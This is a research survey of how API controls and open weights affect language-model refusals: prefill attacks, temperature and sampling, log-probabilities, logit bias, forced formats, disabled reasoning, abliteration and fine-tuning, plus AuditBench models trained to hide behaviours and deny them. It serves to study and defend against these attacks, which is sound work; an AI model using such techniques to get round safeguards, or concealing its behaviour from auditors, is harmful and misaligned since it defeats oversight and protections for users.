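Struppek and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust to prefills than smaller ones. They base this mainly on any-strategy rates within each model family, but most of these rates are so close to 100% that a difference could hardly appear. The best-strategy rate is a better test because it leaves more room for differences to appear.

Among the Llama 3 instruct models, the most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 87.2% of requests to the 1B model and 91.1% of requests to the 405B model. The larger model was more resistant to plain requests, for which the success rate for five attempts was 64.2% on the 1B model and 23.5% on the 405B model. Whatever makes the larger Llama models refuse more reliably evidently has little effect once someone else has written the start of the response.

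The Qwen3 models show no steady trend with size. With the prefill in the reasoning channel, the best-strategy rate fell from 81.6% for the 0.6B model to 55.3% for the 14B model, but it was 81.6% again for the 32B model. In the later Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, the larger models did worse, with rates of 25.7% for the 4B model, 28.5% for the 30B model and 43.0% for the 235B model. Three models are too few to establish that size caused the increase.

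### Keeping or skipping the reasoning

A caller can place a prefill at the start of a model's reasoning, or close the reasoning channel and prefill the final answer. When prefills in the reasoning channel succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the harmful content usually appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these replies as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs them can read the reasoning. In a product that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

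gpt-oss-120b mostly held when its reasoning stage was intact. Its reasoning typically explained briefly why the request was not allowed, and a refusal followed. Across all 23 kinds of prefill, the any-strategy rate was 25.1%. When the caller skipped the reasoning, the rate was 100.0%, and for the smaller gpt-oss-20b it was 99.4%. On StrongREJECT, a second set of 313 harmful requests, the rates for gpt-oss-120b were 18.5% with the reasoning and 94.9% without it. This agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b's decision to refuse emerges gradually as it reasons. A configuration that leaves out the reasoning also leaves out much of the protection.

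The 25.1% figure is a cautious estimate, because both classifiers had to flag the same reply as harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard alone gave 40.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard alone gave 84.4%. Qwen3Guard probably flags too much, since it also found a harmful reply to 46.9% of the requests without any prefill. Still, the model looks less resistant under either classifier alone.

Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. On 500 mathematics problems, almost all kinds of prefill lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. That may matter little to someone who only wants factual information. The reasoning stage resisted generic prefills much better than prefills tailored to a particular model. A prefill that matched the way gpt-oss normally begins its reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by only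 4.8 points. A tailored prefill also raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32.4% to 54.8%.

### Hosted reasoning models

Brůna and colleagues tested three models through hosted APIs that still accepted prefills: Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested three opening conditions (no opening, a fixed one, and one written for the request), each with and without supplied harmful reasoning. The design used 100 AdvBench requests for each model in each of the six combinations, or 1,800 cases in total.

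An uncensored open model wrote the harmful reasoning for each request, and the team put this reasoning in the reasoning field of DeepSeek's API. The other two APIs have no such field, so the team put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the visible reply instead. The table gives attack success rates.

| What the caller supplied | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
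|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Fixed opening | 1% | 19% | 78% |
| Fixed opening and reasoning | 1% | 65% | 99% |
| Opening written for the request | 1% | 56% | 83% |
| Opening written for the request and reasoning | 0% | 76% | 97% |

Supplied reasoning had almost no effect on its own, but it made an opening much more effective. On DeepSeek, it raised the fixed opening's success rate from 19% to 65%. Brůna and colleagues explain this by where the supplied text ends. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal, while the opening stopped partway through a sentence, which made a compliant continuation much more likely. They didn't measure these probabilities. Cutting the supplied reasoning off partway through a sentence would test this directly, by showing whether it then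 worked without an opening.

This result is compatible with the open-weight results, in which prefills placed in the reasoning channel often succeeded without any further opening, because the two tests measured different things. The open-weight models continued the reasoning themselves, and harmful text there counted as a success. Brůna and colleagues supplied completed reasoning, so the model wrote only the answer.

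With the fixed opening, 19% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's replies counted as full successes, and another 22% were partial hits, in which the model broke off. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke off in at most 8% of replies, and full successes never exceeded 1%.

The results don't show what protected Claude. Callers can't turn off the safeguards on Anthropic's API, while Google's safety filters for Gemini 3 are off by default, so the comparison is between whole services, not just the models' training. The tests also used only one dataset, and DeepSeek V4 Flash graded all the replies, including its own. These weaknesses can't plausibly explain a gap between 1% and 99%. Smaller gaps are less certain, and the difference between 65% and 76% on DeepSeek could be partly due to chance.

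### Prefills in safety tests and audits

Researchers also use prefills to study behaviour that a model rarely shows on its own. A tester can insert the start of a harmful plan into a transcript to see whether the model continues it, or replay another model's work to see how the tested model continues from there.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well prefills uncover hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools.

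The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and letting it write prefills brought no improvement. The rate rose to 51.6% when a second model wrote many varied prefills and returned all the resulting replies to the agent. The same kind of help with raw text completion, which drops the chat template, gave a rate of 58.0%. Prefills evidently could draw out useful evidence, but the agent needed help to use them well.

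The gains came mostly from versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Versions that had learned it from example conversations showed modest gains, which largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. That training included prefills that had previously drawn out a confession. A model can therefore learn to reveal less under a prefill, at least about one particular secret.

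### Whether models detect text they did not write

A prefill presents someone else's words as the model's own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or edited. The paper measures *detection*, which is whether the model, when asked, correctly answers that it didn't write all of the text. It also measures *resistance*, which is whether the model returns to the answer it would normally give, with or without commenting on the prefill.

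The team used 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee, rather than harmful requests, because a model might object to harmful content without recognising that someone else had written it. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option as reasoning, as the start of the answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

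Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their location, and never flagged its own unedited text. When the insertion took the form of reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the insertions.

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (0.08). When the insertion was the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%. If another model had rephrased the insertion in its own style, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the tested model's usual preference.

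This weakens one explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5's near-immunity, which Brůna and colleagues suggest is consistent with prefill awareness. If detecting a prefill rarely leads to resistance on harmless preferences, Haiku may instead be better at refusing partway through a reply, whoever wrote the beginning. The two studies used very different content, so neither explanation is certain.

Detection rates also depend heavily on the test. With the most favourable form of the question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions written as reasoning. But 97% of the explanations analysed for such cases cited an unusual structure, mainly visible reasoning tags, which the model seldom writes in answer to a casual question. Those tags came from the experiment, because outsiders can't edit the model's real reasoning.

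Wang and colleagues found similar problems in more realistic transcripts. Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 88% of transcripts where the assistant had already begun harmful actions, but the team couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because models rarely produce such transcripts themselves. On programming tasks, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, so a high rate of disowning text doesn't necessarily mean good detection. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, without asking who had written it, the models almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

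How much it matters that a model notices a prefill depends on the prefill's purpose. In a test of whether prefill attacks work, a refusal caused by detection is real protection, because an attacker would meet the same refusal. But if a tester uses a prefill to learn what a model would do after beginning a harmful action by itself, the model may stop because it recognises the insertion, and the test would then make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers report detection and resistance separately and make their prefills more realistic.

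Outsiders can run such checks only where a service accepts prefills. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and fewer than a third reliably continued a supplied opening. A provider that removes the feature blocks an attack but also leaves independent testers with one fewer way to examine the model.

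## Sampling settings, output probabilities and other API controls

Besides prefills, many APIs give callers other ways to influence a reply without changing the request. Callers can change how each token is sampled, read the token probabilities, restrict the reply to a format, or turn off the reasoning. Each of these can make a refusal less likely. In 2026, Anthropic removed several such controls from its newest models, in most cases without giving a safety reason.

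### Temperature and the chance of a refusal

Before each draw, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. Software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the model can begin its reply in only two ways, with a refusal or with an agreement, and the refusal's logit is 3 points higher. The probability of the agreement is then $1/(1+e^{3/T})$.

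| Temperature | Chance of agreement | Chance of at least one agreement in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 38.5% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 86.7% |

Raising the temperature moves all the probabilities closer together, whichever response the model favours. If agreement had the 3-point lead, a higher temperature would make refusals more common. A safety-trained model usually favours refusing harmful requests, and a high temperature makes those refusals less likely. With harmless requests it favours helping, so a high temperature should produce a few more false refusals.

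Top-p can cancel the effect. At temperature 1, the refusal has a probability of 95.3%, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the refusal, and the chance of agreement drops from 4.7% to zero. At temperature 2, the refusal's probability is 81.8%, so top-p keeps both openings and the chance of agreement stays at 18.2%. This assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p, as most programs do. Predicting the effect of one setting therefore requires knowing the others.

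Provider defaults matter for the same reason. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool errors. If a model has a 99.5% chance of refusing and a 0.5% chance of agreeing, the old default allows it to agree and the new one does not.

A real model samples from many thousands of tokens at every position. High temperatures also make text less coherent, so a harmful answer at temperature 2 may be of little use to the person who asked for it.

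### Repeated attempts

If each reply has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each reply has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. This figure applies only if every request has the same 2% chance. If 2% of requests always worked and the rest never did, the average would still be 2%, but trying a request 50 times would succeed no more often than trying it once.

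Real models lie between these extremes and differ widely. In Struppek and colleagues' tests without prefills, increasing the number of attempts from five to 115 hardly raised Kimi K2 Thinking's rate of harmful answers but nearly tripled Llama 3.1 405B's.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of sampling settings, and its result also depended on repetition. It tested 11 open models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, under dozens of settings for temperature, top-k and top-p, removed the system prompt, and kept the worst reply to each request. The misalignment rate rose from 0% to more than 95%. With about 50 independent attempts per request, a 6% chance of a misaligned reply on each attempt would be enough to produce that figure. The figure is therefore much better evidence of what a persistent caller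 could get from models of that period than of the risk of any single setting.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model refuses a request in one run and complies with it in another. For models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average rate of these flips was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The models were therefore less consistent at the higher temperature, but because a flip can go in either direction, the increase doesn't show that they became less safe on average.

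The 7.8% is unexpected because the random seed shouldn't matter at temperature 0. The likely causes are small rounding differences in parallel hardware, which can decide a near tie between two tokens, and judges that score nearly identical replies differently. Anthropic warns developers that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. The study checked its main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Haiku ran at temperature 1, so its own verdicts could have varied.

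A single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three replies per request. Three replies are enough to show what a model usually does, but not to find rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer 2% of the time will refuse three times in a row in 94% of tests.

The simplest remedy is to lower the temperature, but that makes replies less varied, which matters for creative work. To keep the variety, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes first generating the start of a reply at temperature 0. If that start is a refusal, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the software discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature. In the two-option example, this would reduce the chance of agreement at temperature 2 from 18.2% to zero.

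The method can't help when the most likely reply is already harmful. It could also make false refusals more persistent. If a refusal of a harmless question leads by only 0.2 points, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 answers the question 45% of the time, so the user can try again. With the gate, every attempt would be refused.

### Log-probabilities and logit bias

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability of each generated token and of its most likely alternatives. In the example at temperature 1, the log-probabilities are −0.05 for the refusal and −3.05 for the agreement. The difference equals the 3-point lead, so a single reply shows how strongly the model favours refusing.

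Testers need about 750 replies to estimate a 2% failure rate to within one percentage point by counting failures. Log-probabilities can show them that a model is becoming more likely to comply with harmful requests before it has complied once. They cover only the reported tokens, so they don't give the probability of a complete harmful answer. Attackers can use the same information to learn that a reworded request came closer to working, even though the model still refused.

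*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used log-probabilities to guide an automatic search and reached a 100% attack success rate on several models, including Llama 2 Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Claude models of the time didn't return log-probabilities, but prefills or prompts transferred from other models reached the same rate on them, so withholding log-probabilities alone gave little protection. These models are now old, and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the prefills in Brůna and colleagues' tests.

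*Logit bias* lets the caller add a number to the logit of a chosen token. Adding 3 to the agreement's logit would make the two openings equally likely, and adding 6 would give the agreement a probability of 95.3%. This resembles a prefill but is cruder, because a refusal can begin in many ways and the bias normally applies at every position in the reply, so it also distorts the text that follows. Brůna and colleagues list logit bias as another way to force an opening, along with system prompts that dictate the form of the reply and examples that establish a pattern, but they tested only prefills.

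The clearest measured harm from logit bias is the exposure of model weights, not the weakening of refusals. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) combined logit bias with returned log-probabilities to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

### Forced formats and forced tool calls

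Developers often need replies that a program can read, such as JSON with certain fields. With *constrained decoding*, the software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token in $A$ is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

Suppose the model gives a refusal word a probability of 95% and an opening brace 1%. If the format allows only the brace, the brace's probability becomes 100%. The model can then refuse only if the format leaves room for it, such as in a free-text field. If every field takes its value from a fixed list, the model can't write a refusal.

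Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, moved harmful content out of the user's message and into the definition of the output format. They reported an attack success rate of about 96% across open and commercial models, including GPT-4o. The attack blocks refusals and also hides the request from checks that examine only the message. An ordinary developer who asks for JSON can unintentionally remove the model's usual way of declining. Adding a field or value that means "declined" restores it with little effort.

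Forced tool use raises a similar problem. When an API requires the model to call a tool, whether any tool or a specific one, the model can't reply in plain text, which is how models normally refuse. It could still refuse by calling the tool with empty or harmless arguments, but ordinary refusal training gives it little practice at this.

### Turning off the reasoning

Struppek and colleagues repeatedly sent plain requests to gpt-oss-120b and found that skipping the reasoning can weaken refusals even without a prefilled agreement. Their result may overstate the effect of turning reasoning off with an official switch on a hosted API, because they skipped the reasoning by closing its channel, whereas a provider that offers a switch has presumably trained and tested the model in that mode. A fair test would compare the same hosted model with reasoning on and off, on the same requests, and separate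 the model's refusals from those of any classifier.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the newest Claude models decide how much to think and answer easier questions directly, so "always on" thinking doesn't mean that they reason before every reply. The exceptions are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which think before almost every reply at high effort and above. Callers can influence how much the models think through the effort setting and the prompt, so a harmful request that looks simple might get a reply without any reasoning.

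### Controls that Anthropic has removed

Anthropic's documentation shows the removals model by model. The first sign came in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, and five larger changes followed.

| Control | Claude models that began to reject it | Stated reason | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it | Structured outputs or direct instructions |
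| Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | None given | Instructions in the prompt |
| Turning the reasoning off | Fable 5 (June 2026), Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | None given | A lower effort setting |
| Forcing a tool call | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | None given | Instructions on when to use the tool, with a strict format for its inputs |
| Editing the conversation before a reasoning block | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for new accounts (September 2026), Fable 5.2 for all accounts (November 2026) | Protection against distillation, and against replaying reasoning under adversarial instructions | New messages added at the end of the conversation |

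Prefills are a well-documented weakness, but the only reason Anthropic's guide gives for removing them is that developers no longer need them. One of the former uses it lists is avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says that Claude has become much better at refusing appropriately and that clear prompting should now be enough. The change applies only to the last assistant turn, so callers can still insert their own assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

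When Anthropic removed the sampling settings, it advised using prompting instead. Opus 5.5 also dropped forced tool use and the switch for reasoning. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives replacements for both but doesn't explain why they were removed. Opus 5 had allowed reasoning to be turned off only at effort levels up to "high", and Anthropic had warned that with reasoning off, the model could write tool calls as plain text or leave internal tags in its visible reply. These are reliability problems, and Anthropic doesn't give them as the reason for removing the switch.

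Anthropic gives two reasons for restricting edits to conversation history. The first is to prevent distillation, in which outsiders train their own models on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but someone who edited the conversation before a reasoning block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation at industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain capabilities without gaining Anthropic's safeguards. This safety argument concerns other companies' models, not Claude's own refusals. The second reason, which Anthropic gives developers, is to stop callers from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another set that may be adversarial.

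The check still lets a caller send an edited conversation if they drop the affected reasoning blocks, and Claude then replies without its earlier reasoning. The check therefore protects the reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the conversation really took place.

### The same controls at other providers

Brůna and colleagues recorded what the main endpoints accepted when they ran their tests in 2026.

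| Endpoint | Continues a prefill | Accepts edited reasoning | Safety filter on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes, and callers can't turn it off |
| DeepSeek V4, beta endpoint | Yes | Yes | Not documented |
| Gemini 3, Google's native endpoint | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's two main endpoints | No, they ignore it | No | Not recorded |

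"No" in the column on edited reasoning means only that the API has no field for it. The team still imitated a reasoning block in its prefills for Claude and Gemini.

Google's two rows show how a provider can close one route and leave another open. The team sent all of its prefills for Gemini 3 Flash Preview through the compatibility endpoint, and it reported the problem to the affected providers in May 2026. Compatibility endpoints, which let developers switch providers without rewriting their code, are common; Anthropic launched one in February 2025. Each translates requests in its own way, so a provider that wants to remove a control has to check all of its endpoints.

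Endpoints also differ in whether they reject an unsupported setting or ignore it. Anthropic's API returns an error when a request to Opus 4.7 sets a temperature, while OpenRouter accepts the same request and discards the setting. A researcher who compared refusals at temperatures 0 and 1 through OpenRouter would be comparing two samples at the default, and might wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect. Until June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its two settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Similarly, a researcher testing prefills on OpenAI's endpoints could mistake an ordinary refusal for resistance to an attack that never reached the model.

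### Filters and classifiers

Removing API controls limits what a caller can do to the model. A safety classifier can block a harmful reply regardless of the temperature or output format used. Google's filters for Gemini 3 are off by default, so operators have to turn them on.

Anthropic runs classifiers as part of its service. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers that check requests and also run while the model writes its reply. Opus 5 had a classifier for cybersecurity, and Opus 5.5 added one for biology. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal and names the policy area. An application that doesn't read this field may treat the refusal as an empty answer.

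A classifier reduces the risk from repeated attempts but doesn't remove it. If it blocks 90% of harmful replies, the chance of one getting through in the example at temperature 2 falls from 18.2% to 1.8% per attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 60%. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that catches one version of a harmful answer will tend to catch similar ones, which would make the real figure lower.

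The same 50 attempts would also trigger the classifier about eight times, giving the provider stronger evidence of abuse than a single refusal would. Since October 2026, companies that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so Anthropic can restrict that customer without cutting off the whole company. Someone running a model on their own computer faces no such restriction.

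Classifiers also cause false refusals. Cybersecurity isn't among the low-error categories in which Anthropic charges for early refusals, so false refusals are presumably more common there. Organizations that do legitimate security work can apply for reduced restrictions. Among its most capable models, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to verified organizations and the equally capable Fable 5.2 to everyone. Two customers can therefore send the same request to equally capable models and get different answers.

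Developers can also have the API automatically send a declined request to a second model. For cybersecurity refusals on Opus 5, Anthropic recommends falling back to the older Opus 4.8. This is useful when the refusal was a mistake, but it complicates testing because the reply may come from a model with different training and classifiers. A refusal rate measured on the whole service is then no longer the refusal rate of the model named in the request.

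### Costs to developers and researchers

Each removal breaks existing software. The upgrade from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 can break code that relies on prefills, sampling settings, fixed reasoning budgets or an older computer-use tool. Anthropic's Python library hasn't defined the sampling settings since August 2026, so code that passes them fails before it sends a request.

Edited history causes the most work because many harmless programs rely on it. Some rewrite the system prompt with the current time before every request. Others insert a reminder and delete it on the next turn, add or remove tools partway through a session, or summarise old messages to save space. Anthropic considers summarising the most likely reason a program will need changes. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but that can make replies much longer and more expensive, so Anthropic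 recommends it only as a temporary fix.

Some of the effects help developers. When the earlier parts of a conversation never change, the API can reuse more cached text, which makes it cheaper and faster. Fixed sampling settings also prevent operators from weakening refusals by raising the temperature. *The Instability of Safety* recommends low temperatures where safety is critical, but anyone building on Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model can't lower the temperature either. Their remaining options are to sample several replies and compare them, or to check the model's output with a classifier.

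Researchers can't vary the temperature on the newest Claude models to see how their refusals change. They also can't set it to zero to reduce randomness, so they need more replies for the same precision. Comparing generations is harder too, because a refusal rate for Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 and one for Haiku 5.5 at its fixed settings differ in both the model and the sampling settings. The fair comparison is to run both models at their defaults.

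Older models keep their controls until they are retired. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, but researchers can ask for continued access to them. Studies of prefills on hosted Claude models can therefore continue, though on models that most customers have left.

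## What releasing the weights hands to users

A provider can remove prefills or sampling settings from its API because every request passes through its servers. Once it releases the weights, whoever runs them controls the whole configuration and decides whether to use a safety classifier.

The developer also loses the ability to undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that if gpt-oss-120b had a similar problem, because people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected model, but it can't recall the old copies or make sure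 they are all updated (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). It also can't see who is misusing the model or close their accounts.

Some of this control passes to other companies. *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights split the provider's role among the developer, the site that distributes the files, the teams that fine-tune the model and the companies that build products with it. A commercial host can still run a classifier or ban a customer, but the customer can switch hosts or run the model privately.

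### From a text field to retraining

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and public fine-tuning software. Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to a model developer's. The table applies these groups to the changes that open weights allow, listed roughly in order of difficulty.

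| Change | Least capable group that could make it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the safety classifier | Ordinary users | Nothing |
| Change the system prompt or sampling settings | Ordinary users | A text field or a slider |
| Replace the chat template | Ordinary users | Pasting text into a settings box |
| Download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed | Ordinary users | A download |
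| Prefill the reply | Ordinary users with a little code | A few lines |
| Edit the refusals out of the weights | Skilled developers | Public model-editing tools |
| Fine-tune the refusals away | Skilled developers | Sometimes minutes and tens of dollars |
| Retrain the model for a dangerous skill | Well-resourced actors | Expert data and possibly millions of dollars |

The fourth row makes the later rows matter to far more people, because only one person has to edit or fine-tune a model and upload it for others to use. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

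The table leaves out the cost of running the model. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the added risk from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Commercial hosts lower the hardware barrier because customers can rent access and still control much of the configuration.

### Changing the configuration or changing the weights

Struppek and colleagues compared prefills with *abliteration*, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. They sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of three models. The last column gives the earlier result of trying all 115 prefills on the unedited models.

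| Model | Refusals edited out, five attempts | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning skipped for prefills) | 98.3% | 100.0% |

The paper concludes that prefilling roughly matches editing the weights, but it compares 115 attempts on the original models with five on the edited ones. With five attempts each, editing the weights worked far better on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the best kind of prefill succeeded on only 32.4% of requests. The difference was much smaller on the other two models. Someone who studies Qwen3-Next Thinking can close the gap without editing the weights. A prefill that imitated the model's usual reasoning and then cut it short succeeded on 83.8% of requests.

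The team also compared the quality of the harmful answers. For each request, they took the highest-scoring answer from each method, favouring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 judge which was clearer, more complete and deeper. GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first answer. It chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% of cases for the Qwen Instruct model and 92.2% for the Qwen Thinking model. Tailored prefills raised the prefilled answers' share to 28.5% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

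Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. The prefill method presumably had many more answers to choose from for each request, which would favour it. The Qwen results are more convincing than the gpt-oss result because the edited models did better there despite that disadvantage.

### What a refusal rate can support

An open model's refusal rate describes how the released version behaves when users don't modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open releases for estimating possible harm from refusal rates, since a determined attacker won't use the released version. The OpenAI team further trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, which consists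 of graduate-level science questions.

On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so the score gave almost no information about what it knew. After the team removed its refusals and trained it further on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Refusals remain useful in a product whose operator wants them and keeps the configuration intact, and they stop people who ask for something harmful on impulse and go no further. But to show that an open model won't help a determined person do serious harm, a developer has to show that it would be of little help even when it complies, because evidence that it refuses isn't enough. This matters more as models grow, because the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards widens with scale, according to research that Tse and colleagues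 cite.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried to show this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

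For biology, the training combined web browsing with specialist data. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

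For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. The gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which specialised training didn't fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

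This study provides much better evidence than a refusal rate. It also covers simpler configuration changes, such as a prefill or a missing template, because these can make a model more willing to answer and the retrained model was already willing. However, the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI was testing its own product. The comparison models received no such training, so the study probably understates what attackers could do with them and overstates how much gpt-oss added. The results date from mid-2025 and don't cover stronger open models released since.

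Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading open-weight developers. Only OpenAI reported testing its model by tampering with it, and none reported training its model to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without publishing it.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. A prefill can still make the model start an answer, but the model can't recall facts it never learned.

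In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data. A program searched every document for biology terms related to weapons. In the strictest version, it dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

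The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Defences that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the team's defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

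OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The most likely explanation is that half of a large amount of biology text is still plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their topic. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, so their results don't settle how well strict filtering would work in a frontier model.

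*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. It reports that this reduces unwanted abilities with less damage to the others, and that the effect grows with model size. But the largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the paper warns that a much larger one might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

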